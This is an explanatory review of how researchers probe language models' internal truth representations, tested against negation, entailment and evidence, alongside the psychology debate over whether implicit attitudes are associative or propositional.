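# Testing whether internal truth representations in language models update on evidence and logic

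## How researchers read what a model represents as true

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record. In many models, a simple classifier can use the activations alone to distinguish true sentences from false ones. This classifier is called a truth probe, and the pattern it detects is called a truth representation.

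Some researchers interpret such a probe as reading what the model believes, but belief normally involves more than matching the facts. Someone who believes that Paris is in France holds a proposition, which can be true or false, and should revise it in response to good evidence, reject its negation and accept what follows from it. Merely associating "Paris" with "France" requires none of this. Psychologists have used this distinction to study human attitudes, and researchers can apply it to language models without assuming that models believe things in the full human sense.

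### From a sentence to a vector

A language model first splits a sentence such as "The earth is round" into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from its current value and the vectors of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that probing studies often use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

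Information in these models passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "The" can't hold anything about "round". Most studies read the vector at the last token because it can draw on the whole sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reason in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that if the model computes and stores whether the sentence is true, that information should be available there.

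The choice of layer is less obvious. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far apart true and false statements lie at each layer, relative to the spread within each group, and picks the layer where this ratio is highest, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. But no single layer suits every kind of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that simple facts become separable in early to middle layers and arithmetic much later, and that probes on early layers may detect surface features of a sentence that only correlate with its truth.

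### Building the probe

Researchers start with a list of statements whose truth values are known. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote theirs from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "x is larger than y", and kept to simple, uncontroversial claims that the model very likely gets right. Researchers run each statement through the model, save the last-token vector at the chosen layer, and subtract the average of all the vectors to centre the data on zero. They then look for a truth direction, a line through the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.

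The simplest method takes the difference in means. If μ⁺ is the average vector of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product θ · x measures how far the vector x lies along the direction θ, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, called the probe score.

Logistic regression has the same form, p(x) = σ(w · x), but an optimiser chooses w so that the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. More elaborate classifiers seem to add little. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four types and reports that logistic regression was more accurate than a small neural network.

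Contrast-consistent search does without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would still work where people cannot tell what is true. They answered each question both ways, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and subtracted the average "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from their respective groups, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. They then trained a linear probe to minimise, on average over the pairs,

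[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two scores sum to one. The second penalises the trivial solution of scoring both at one half. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy in their evaluation.

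A probe's score on its own training data is weak evidence, because with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred statements, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling, including a random one. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20%, then on different datasets. Bao and colleagues added a control by replacing the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Held-out performance fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned in training.

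Those figures are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROCs). An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance level. It does not measure calibration. If a probe is calibrated, about 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. Even a calibrated score may not be the model's own degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probe is trained to give accurate probabilities, while the model is trained for something else.

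### A worked example

Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers, and four statements gave the activations below. The two true statements average (3, 2) and the two false ones average (1, 0), so θ = (2, 2). The third column subtracts the overall average, (2, 1).

| Statement | Activation | Centred | θ · x | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 3) | (1, 2) | 6 | 0.998 |
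| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Tokyo is in France (false) | (1, −1) | (−1, −2) | −6 | 0.002 |

Both true statements score higher than both false ones, so the AUROC is 1. A new statement, "Rome is in Italy", has activation (3, 2), which gives θ · x = 4 and a score of 0.98.

Suppose the first number tracks truth and the second tracks how familiar the sentence sounds. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false but a common mistake, so its activation might be (1, 4). Centred, this is (−1, 3), which also gives 4 and a score of 0.98. The probe's score rises with familiarity because familiarity and truth rose together in its training data. Logistic regression without a penalty would avoid the error here, since the first number separates the four statements by the widest margin. With 4,096 dimensions, however,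 researchers don't know beforehand which numbers track truth and which track familiarity.

### Answering, representing and using

A model's answer, the score of a probe on its activations, and the information that drives its behaviour can all differ. A researcher can score the answer by asking the model whether a statement is correct (A) or incorrect (B) and computing P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), as *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does. Burns and colleagues found that putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their probe stayed accurate (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

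*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did. The model answered YES every time, yet a probe on its activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, on argument structures absent from the probe's training. The gap between the model's own output scores for YES and NO also ranked the conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it favoured YES in every case. Moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, so most of what looked like concealed knowledge was a bias towards answering YES. A probe's advantage over a model's answer therefore means little until researchers have checked the probabilities behind that answer.

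It is harder to establish that a model uses the information a probe extracts. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. His forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's opinions, because the uncle acts on the opinions he gave as advice. A probe may likewise extract information that the model never uses.

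The standard check is to intervene on the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far LLaMA-2-13B moved towards labelling them TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. They learned directions from statements about cities and applied them to statements about Spanish translations. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77, although the two classified the translation statements about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the same gap between classifying statements and changing answers in three newer models. Their best truthfulness probes, with AUROCs of at least 0.96, shifted the models' answers only 21–64% as much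 as the difference in means did when both had an equal side effect on unrelated text.

A strong effect also does not prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark derived another direction from non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings, rather than from true and false statements, and it scored 0.70 in the same experiment.

### What else an accurate probe may track

The most basic alternative explanation for a probe's high accuracy is that it detects wording rather than truth. To test this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. On most of the datasets, the classifiers did little better than guessing. On the two about larger and smaller numbers, they reached 0.99 and 0.97 accuracy, so a high probe score on those datasets is almost no evidence that the model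 represents truth. Accuracy on a different topic from the one used in training is much better evidence. When Garg trained a classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to chance (0.49), whereas probes on the model's activations had reached 0.97.

A probe may also detect plausibility instead of truth, which is a subtler problem because true sentences tend to be likely ones. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to statements about cities correlates with their truth at 0.85, but for the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained probes only to tell likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on datasets where likelihood doesn't match truth. This is good evidence that models represent more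 about truth than the likelihood of the text. Plausibility can still account for much of a probe's score, though. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusion, their probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.82, well above the 0.5 that a pure test of inference would give.

It is hard to tell whether a probe detects truth or common belief, because researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and such statements are also widely believed, easy to verify and acceptable to assert. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate truth from common belief. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that any labelled dataset could rule out every property that accompanies truth in this way. They also found that probes trained on affirmative sentences did badly on negated ones.

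Training a probe without labels makes it even harder to know whether it has found truth or some other feature. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that contrast-consistent search cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of a question. A probe can achieve a perfect loss by scoring the "Yes" version 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and scoring the "No" version the opposite way, because the two scores then always sum to one and one of them is always zero. The problem also appeared in their experiments. When they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to film reviews, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

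Even a direction that tracks truth could have been learned by association, without inference. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements appeared alongside true ones and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and later came to separate true from false along a line, because distinguishing true text from false helped it predict the next words. This suggests how truth representations could arise but leaves open what they do once they exist, and one learned from co-occurrence might still respond to reasons.

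### From accuracy to change

Most of these tests concern parametric knowledge, which a model stores in its weights during training. A prompt can also supply information. For example, training can't establish whether "The children are wet" is true of a picture the model has never seen, but the description "Four children are playing in some water" makes it very likely. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes P(H), the probability of a hypothesis on its own, from P(H|Q), its probability given a premise Q. A probe might measure either probability.

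A probe would score just as well on a fixed list of statements if the model had only stored a separate "true" or "false" tag for each familiar sentence. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the evidence, through the prompt or further training, and measure how the scores change using the same probe. For example, the truth direction in *Social Priors* (2026), fitted once on Qwen3-32B, still separated held-out true and false statements in 15 further-trained versions of the model, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00.

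Even when a probe is frozen, its scores can change for reasons unrelated to truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain text to chat conversations and found that the change of format shifted all the scores but left the direction intact, so it compares gaps between statements' scores instead of absolute values. A change in score is also weak evidence of updating, because a premise that mentions Paris could raise the score of every sentence about Paris by association. A test therefore has to show that the scores of statements the evidence bears on move in the direction logic requires, while the scores of unrelated statements stay the same.

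## The human precedent: do implicit attitudes respond to evidence and logic?

Psychologists distinguished belief from association in people long before anyone probed a language model. A person may sincerely say that all races deserve equal treatment and still react negatively to black faces. Psychologists call the automatic evaluation behind such a reaction an implicit attitude, and they measure it indirectly. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), participants use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. If they sort faster when black faces share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant words, researchers infer a negative implicit attitude. In the affect misattribution procedure (AMP), participants see a picture flashed before an unfamiliar symbol and rate how pleasant the symbol is. Researchers assume that feelings about the picture will influence the rating.

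Each test yields a number, as a truth probe does, and we can't tell from the number alone what produced it. Someone with a negative score may only associate a group with unpleasantness, so that one brings the other to mind. Or they may also believe, without being aware of it, that members of the group are dangerous. That belief can be false, and evidence could undermine it.

### Mandelbaum's criterion

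Most psychologists assumed that implicit attitudes were associations. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, objects that they used "association" for three different things. Associative learning is the acquisition of a mental state through repeated pairing or reward. An associative structure is a mental state in which one representation is linked to another and activates it, as "salt" activates "pepper". Such a link is neither true nor false. An associative transition is a step from one thought to another that a person makes only because the two have usually occurred together.

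Any of these can occur without the others. Someone who usually goes to the pub at ten may think "I should go to the pub" whenever they think "it is 10pm". Both thoughts are propositions, and only the step between them is associative. Mandelbaum also retells a story, probably apocryphal, about the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, whose students shuffled their papers whenever he wrote on the right side of the board. This conditioning might have left Skinner with a propositional thought, that the students were restless. Researchers therefore can't infer an attitude's structure from how a person acquired it.

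Mandelbaum argues that researchers can infer an attitude's structure from how it changes. An associative structure changes only through extinction or counterconditioning. Extinction presents one of the linked things without the other. For example, a pigeon that has learned to peck a bar for food loses the link if pecking stops bringing food. Counterconditioning pairs a thing with something of the opposite value. An argument does neither, so if a bell makes someone hungry, even an excellent argument against being hungry won't remove the hunger. If an argument can change an attitude, the attitude is therefore not an associative structure.

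Mandelbaum proposes instead that implicit attitudes have propositional structure. On this view, they have parts and relations, and a person can negate them, use them as premises and infer them from other beliefs. For example, a person can infer "there is fire" from "if there is smoke, there is fire" and "there is smoke". An association between smoke and fire would bring fire to mind just as readily after "there is no smoke".

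Failing the criterion doesn't show that a state is an association, because a state that resists argument may be a stubborn belief. Mandelbaum imagines someone who believes that aliens exist and that, if they do, they will dance on the steps of the Washington Monument tomorrow. When nobody comes, the person may believe in aliens more firmly. That is irrational, but an association can't be irrational, because only a state that bears on evidence can be. This makes Mandelbaum's hypothesis hard to refute, since he can attribute any failure to respond to reasons to stubbornness. So it matters how often attitudes respond to reasons and under what conditions.

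### The dual-process view

Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen defend the most developed alternative, the associative-propositional evaluation model. *Unravelling Processes Underlying Evaluation* (2008) describes associative processes as the mere activation of a link between concepts, whether or not the person thinks the link is true, and propositional reasoning as checking evaluations and beliefs. For instance, someone who has often encountered "Muslim" and "terrorist" together in the media may think of terrorism when they see a man who looks Muslim, even though they reject the connection. On this model, an implicit measure detects the activation, and the person expresses the rejection in what they say after reflection.

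A later paper, *Evaluative Conditioning from the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model* (2018), applies the distinction to learning. People often encounter aspirin and headaches together, so associative learning links the two, which by itself would make aspirin seem unpleasant. Propositional learning stores the relation, that aspirin relieves headaches, which makes aspirin seem good. Only propositional learning depends on the relation and on whether the person believes it. Both kinds of learning can happen at the same time and have opposite effects.

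Gawronski and Bodenhausen assume a single associative network with several layers, in which a lower layer represents "aspirin" and "headaches" and a higher one specifies that the first relieves the second. They reject the view, which critics often attribute to their model, that the mind stores associations and propositions in two different formats. A representation in their network is associative because it consists of links along which activation spreads, and propositional because it captures a relation. They regard the choice between the two labels as a matter of semantics. *Associating Versus Proposing or Associating What We Propose*, a comment by Albarracín, Hart and McCulloch on the model's first version, went further and defined propositions as associations in which order matters. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would then differ only in the order of the elements they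 connect.

Gawronski and Bodenhausen disagree with Mandelbaum less than it seems, because they accept that a person's inferences can shape the network on which implicit measures draw. But they claim that the co-occurrence of two things also affects the network separately, even when the person knows that the relation between them implies the opposite or rejects the claim that links them. If they are right, implicit attitudes should often respond to reasons, but less than the reasons warrant.

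### Relations, arguments and suppositions

One of Mandelbaum's main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Gawronski himself, with Walther and Blank (2005). Participants saw a photograph of a stranger, whom we can call Anna, with statements about her that were all positive or all negative. They then saw a second stranger, Ben, and learned whether Anna liked or disliked him. After six such pairs, the researchers measured implicit attitudes with a priming test.

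Suppose people learn that a bad person dislikes Ben. If the mind only adds up associations, "bad" and "dislikes" should make Ben seem doubly bad. If it reasons that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, Ben should seem good. With "good" and "likes" scored as +1 and "bad" and "dislikes" as −1, the first account adds the scores to get −2, and the second multiplies them to get +1.

| Anna | Anna's feeling about Ben | Added | Multiplied | Participants' implicit attitude to Ben |
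|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | likes him | +2 | +1 | positive |
| bad | likes him | 0 | −1 | negative |
| bad | dislikes him | −2 | +1 | positive |

The results match the multiplied column, including the last row, where participants liked Ben. A defender of association might reply that the mind inhibits the negative reaction to Ben, but Mandelbaum points out that inhibition could only remove the dislike and would leave participants neutral about him.

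However, the effect depended on the order of the information. It disappeared in a second experiment, where participants learned how the two strangers were related before they had formed an attitude to either. The facts were the same, so a system that simply drew the conclusion should have drawn it again. Mandelbaum answers that order affects what people notice and remember, and that he needs only one case that association can't explain. His answer is reasonable, but the second experiment still means that a small change in presentation can stop implicit attitudes from following the relation.

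Arguments are a more direct test. Briñol, Petty and McCaslin (2009) gave students strong or weak arguments for hiring more African American professors. The strong ones promised more and better professors at no extra cost to students, and classes a quarter smaller. The weak ones promised that the university would look trendy and its current professors would have more time for themselves. The two texts mentioned African American professors equally often, but students who read the strong arguments showed more positive implicit attitudes towards African Americans on the IAT. Similarly, in a version about vegetables, reading that they contain more vitamins than most supplements improved attitudes, but reading that they look beautiful on plates at weddings did not.

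Equal numbers of mentions don't completely rule out association. Smaller classes appeal to students more than a trendy university does, so the strong arguments may also have linked the professors with better things. Mandelbaum's best reply is that the weak arguments contained positive words too, so they should have had at least some effect if association explained the result, but they had none.

Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) compared repeated pairing with a single supposition. They invented two tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites. Some participants completed 240 rounds that paired one tribe with words such as "barbaric" and the other with words such as "benevolent". Others only supposed that one tribe was peaceful and civilised and the other savage. Both groups showed equally strong preferences on the IAT. In a follow-up, the researchers told the second group that two further tribes, the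 Jebbians and the Haasians, were equivalent to the first two, and the preference extended to the new tribes.

The researchers then tried to reverse the preference. New pairings had no effect, although pairing is the one method that should change an association. Asking participants to suppose that the good tribe was bad and the bad tribe good weakened the preference but didn't reverse it. Neither account predicts this neatly. Mandelbaum can explain it as stubborn belief, and Gawronski and Bodenhausen could attribute it to a trace that the supposition left untouched. Reversal was more complete when participants had a better reason for it. Cone and Ferguson gave people 100 statements about a fictional person that were all positive or all negative, followed by one of the opposite kind. If participants thought the last statement revealed the person's character, their implicit attitude immediately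 matched it, despite the 100 earlier statements.

The best of these designs hold the pairings constant and change only what they imply. Kurdi and Dunham (2021) did this with 3,928 participants in *Sensitivity of implicit evaluations to accurate and erroneous propositional inferences*. They showed people conditional statements about unfamiliar names, such as "if you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere", and then revealed a shape. A blue square implies that Ibbonif is sincere, while a grey blob implies nothing. Some people who see the blob still conclude that Ibbonif is not sincere, which is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Another study in the series used the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which is like concluding from a wet street that it must have rained.

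On both the IAT and the AMP, implicit attitudes reflected what participants had inferred, even when the inference was invalid. For example, a participant who sees the grey blob has encountered the name Ibbonif only alongside a compliment, so association predicts a positive attitude. Only mistaken reasoning would give the participant a reason for a negative attitude, since valid logic doesn't support one either.

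This shows that implicit attitudes reflect more than what has occurred together in the environment, but not that the attitude is itself a proposition. A participant may consciously conclude that Ibbonif is insincere, and this may then create a simple link between the name and a bad feeling. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the attitude can serve as a premise for further inferences that the person hasn't consciously drawn. The study with the equivalent tribes comes closest, but its participants could also have worked out consciously what the Jebbians were like.

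### Negation and its imitations

Implicit attitudes look most associative when a sentence contains "not". Deutsch, Gawronski and Strack (2006) found that some implicit attitudes ignored negation, at least in people without special training, as if "not nice" meant much the same as "nice". Implicit attitudes can also ignore corrections. *A Patchier Picture Still* (Stammers, 2017) describes a study by Han, Olson and Fazio in which implicit attitudes to fictional characters followed what participants heard about them but didn't change when participants learned it was wrong.

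Other experiments found the opposite. Armstrong and Dienes flashed instructions to pick or not to pick a word, too briefly for participants to see them consciously. Participants followed the instructions, including the ones with "not", slightly more often than chance. Peters and Gawronski (2011) showed participants pictures of four strangers paired with character traits, and told them which strangers had those traits and which had the opposite ones. Participants' implicit attitudes matched what was true of each stranger rather than the words next to the picture.

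Even if an implicit attitude responds to negation, that doesn't prove the person applied "not" to a proposition, because three associative explanations could account for a similar result.

One possible explanation is that people store "not nice" as a single unit with its own negative value, much as they understand "nonsense" without working it out from "sense". This could account for the effect with common phrases, but not with a combination that someone has never come across, such as "not punctilious", because they would have no stored unit to retrieve.

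Inhibition is another possibility. "Not" might suppress the good feeling that "nice" produces without producing a bad one. The attitude to a person who is "not nice" would then move no further than neutral, because inhibition can weaken a feeling but not reverse it, which is also why it can't make people like the enemy of an enemy. To count against this explanation, the attitude would have to be clearly below neutral, not just less positive.

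The hardest explanation to exclude is that "not nice" brings "nasty" to mind, and the person becomes associated with the bad feeling that goes with "nasty". This could completely reverse the attitude without any logic. Adjectives without a clear antonym help test this explanation. English has no common word for the opposite of "charismatic", so if "not charismatic" lowers an attitude as much as "not nice" does, an antonym is unlikely to be responsible.

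Even an experiment that excluded all three explanations would provide better evidence about how an attitude forms than about the format in which it is stored. If adding "not" changes a participant's attitude correctly, some step in forming the attitude took account of negation. The result stored in memory could still be a simple link between a person and a value, as with Ibbonif.

A partial response to negation is harder to interpret than a full reversal or no response. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi and colleagues (2024) found that when people process phrases such as "really not good", negation weakens the brain's representation of the adjective but does not turn it into its opposite. So people who understand "not" can still have an internal representation that moves only part of the way. Similarly, if a truth probe's score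 in a language model falls only part of the way under negation, that wouldn't by itself show that the model is merely associating words.

### Patchy attitudes and patchy beliefs

These mixed results suggest a third position, which Levy (2014) defends in *Neither Fish nor Fowl*. He accepts that implicit attitudes have propositional structure but denies that they are beliefs, because they respond too patchily to other mental states. Someone who believes that it is raining will normally combine this with a wish to stay dry, a belief that wet roads are dangerous, and much else. They will also drop the belief if they look outside and see the sun. Implicit attitudes behave in only some of these ways, and only some of the time. They may change in response to testimony but not to its correction, and they can persist for years in someone whose egalitarian beliefs contradict them. Levy calls such states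 patchy endorsements and treats them as a category of their own.

Stammers doubts that patchy endorsements are a separate category from beliefs. For the two to differ in kind, beliefs would need some sort of responsiveness that implicit attitudes always lack. But some implicit attitudes respond to negation, and unconscious processing can handle arithmetic. In one experiment, people who had been shown "9 − 4 − 3" too briefly to notice it were quicker to pronounce "two" than other numbers. They are unlikely to have stored a separate disposition for each sum, because ten digits in three positions give up to 1,000 sums, and it would be strange if the stored dispositions all happened to give correct answers. Likewise, the more new combinations a language model judges correctly, the less plausible it is that the model has stored a separate tag for each.

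Levy could instead say that beliefs and implicit attitudes differ only in how responsive they are. Stammers replies that every belief would then have to be clearly more responsive than every implicit attitude, and many ordinary beliefs are not responsive enough. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, so he could use them in pairs without noticing that all three can't be true. People who prefer a lottery ticket with a high chance of winning often put a higher price on one with a low chance, and some stand by both judgements after researchers explain the conflict. Prejudice can be even harder to change. In an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, a student called Solomon believes that women can't think abstractly,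 and a year at college among women who do might not change his mind.

Stammers concludes that implicit attitudes and beliefs overlap on a continuum of responsiveness, but concedes that implicit attitudes usually respond less. Mandelbaum suggests that responses are patchy because a person may hold many copies of the same belief in separate networks, and an argument may change one copy without reaching the others. This is plausible, but it makes his view even harder to test, since there might always be another copy that the argument missed.

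The continuum is the most useful part of this debate for testing language models. People's beliefs normally fail to update in some places, so a few such failures in a model are weak evidence against its representation being a belief. It is more informative to measure how widely the representation responds to reasons, and whether its failures follow the pattern expected of an association.

### Carrying the criterion over to language models

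Language models learn from which words occur together, but this doesn't guarantee that what they learn is associative, so there is still something to test. Mandelbaum distinguishes how a system learns from the structure of what it learns and from the way one state leads to another. Training on co-occurrence is a fact about the first and doesn't determine the other two. He adds that a network of weighted connections could in principle hold propositional structures, and Gawronski and Bodenhausen's layered network is a proposal for how it might do so.

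Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make a similar point about goals in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Training rewards a model for predicting text accurately, but the goal of a process doesn't determine how the resulting system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, and it produced creatures that track the truth in at least some areas because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Predicting text may likewise be easier for a model that represents what is true. Training therefore doesn't rule out propositional structure in models, though this argument doesn't show that they have it.

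The human criterion needs one adjustment for language models. In people, an attitude change after a single sentence counts against the associative view, because a link should take repeated pairings to build or break. In a language model, almost any sentence in the prompt can change a probe score at once, so a fast change is not evidence of inference. Researchers have to judge the change by its direction and size instead. Further training, which can alter the word pairings a model has learned, is a closer counterpart to extinction and counterconditioning than prompting is.

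The table below shows the probe scores to expect from each kind of representation for the statement "The shop is open" or related statements.

| Test | Example | Propositional representation | Associative representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The shop is not open" | Scores low if "The shop is open" scores high, and the reverse | Scores about the same as "The shop is open", because the words are nearly the same |
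| Entailment | "The shop is open and busy" entails "The shop is open" | The second statement scores at least as high as the first. Rejecting the second lowers the first | Scores rise or fall together according to how closely the words are linked, whichever statement entails the other |
| Relevant evidence | "Customers are going in" | The score rises, by more if the evidence is stronger. "No customers are going in" lowers it | The score depends on shared words and themes, so both sentences may raise it |
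| Irrelevant material | "The shop has a green door" | No change | The score may rise because the sentence mentions the shop |
| Retraction | "The report about customers was about a different shop" | The score returns to about where it was before the report | The score stays high or rises further, because the retraction mentions customers and the shop again |

For example, suppose the score starts at 0.5 and customers are four times as likely to go in if the shop is open as if it is closed. By Bayes' rule, the report should raise the score to (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8, and the retraction should bring it back to 0.5. An associative system might reach 0.8 after the report by chance, but we would have no reason to expect its score to fall again when the retraction repeats the same words.

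The right-hand column describes simple associations, but a richer associative system could pass some of the tests, as the explanations of "not nice" show. It might store "not open" as one unit, suppress "open", or activate "closed". Researchers therefore need to test unfamiliar combinations and statements without obvious opposites, and check whether the same probe passes several of the tests.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, all of which can be met to varying degrees. Accuracy requires that the representation be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Coherence requires that it be logically consistent or follow the rules of probability. It also requires that rewording a claim not change how true it is represented to be, and that the representation cover combined claims such as "Paris is in France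 and Proust was a French author". Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces text. For example, if researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, a model that relies on it might advise someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper.

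None of the four criteria directly requires a representation to update. Coherence covers the negation and entailment tests, but Herrmann and Levinstein define it for beliefs at one time, so it doesn't cover how beliefs should change. Use comes closer, since a model that moves from false beliefs to true ones should do better at its tasks, but it concerns the effects of a change in belief, not the causes. Uniformity matters in practice because, if the truth direction differed between prompts with and without a premise, a researcher couldn't tell a change of belief from a change in how the model encodes it.

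The standard rule for change over time is conditionalization. If P₀ gives someone's degrees of belief before they learn E and P₁ gives them afterwards, then for any statement H,

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E) = P₀(H and E) / P₀(E).

Herrmann and Levinstein do not require this of language models. Philosophers agree less about constraints on belief over time than about constraints at a single time, and in 2024 there were no sophisticated methods for comparing probe readings taken at different times. They hesitate to require stability during training, when the weights change, but think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single prompt, when the weights are fixed.

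Fixed weights also allow coherence to do some of the work of a rule for updating. If a probe score after a premise is the model's conditional degree of belief, the rules of probability connect it to the score without the premise:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The score without a premise must therefore lie between the scores after E and after its negation, or equal both. If "The shop is open" scores 0.5 alone but 0.8 after either "Customers are going in" or "No customers are going in", no value of P(E) makes the scores consistent, because any weighted average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. Unless adding a sentence raises all scores regardless of content, the most likely explanation is that the model associates customers with open shops and the "no" has no effect.

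## Do truth probes handle "not", "and" and "or"?

If a probe score shows whether a model represents a proposition as true, adding "not" to a sentence should reverse the score, and joining two sentences with "and" should give a high score only when both are true. The first tests with negation gave poor results. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the probes or the models caused them.

### Probes that failed on negated sentences

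Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used small neural networks as truth probes. Their statements covered six topics, including animals, companies and scientific facts, and they tested each probe on a topic it hadn't been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta with 60 layers, and added a seventh set of statements, about capitals. They trained ten probes for each topic and layer and kept the most accurate. Accuracy on the topic left out of training ranged from 69% to 97%.

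They then negated some of the statements about facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, but five of the six probes did worse. Adding the affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with negated sentences from the other topic, helped only a little.

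| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, wider training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, wider training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

If the probes had detected a pure association, which "not" does not affect, they would have been wrong about every negated statement whose original they got right, and their accuracy would have fallen from 81% on facts to about 19% on negated facts. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might instead detect "true and contains no negation". Such a probe would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time. The actual accuracy on negated facts was 37%, between the two.

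They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that accompanies truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones. That is a fair conclusion about the probes, but the model may still represent the truth of negated sentences. Training a probe on affirmative sentences doesn't favor a feature that also works for negated ones, so the probe could miss such a feature even if the model has it.

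Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of a sentence and its negation. Its loss fell close to zero, but its accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. The probe separated sentences by whether they contained the negation, even though the researchers had rescaled the two groups to hide this difference.

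### A second truth direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, took this failure as their starting point and offered a geometric explanation. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions rather than one. Their account approximates the activation a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a second direction along which true and false swap sides when a sentence is negated.

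The product τ·p is 1 for both "Paris is in France" (1 × 1) and "Paris is not in France" (−1 × −1). So t_P tracks whether the sentence would be true without the "not", and only t_G tracks whether the whole sentence is true. An association between "Paris" and "France" would track the same thing as t_P.

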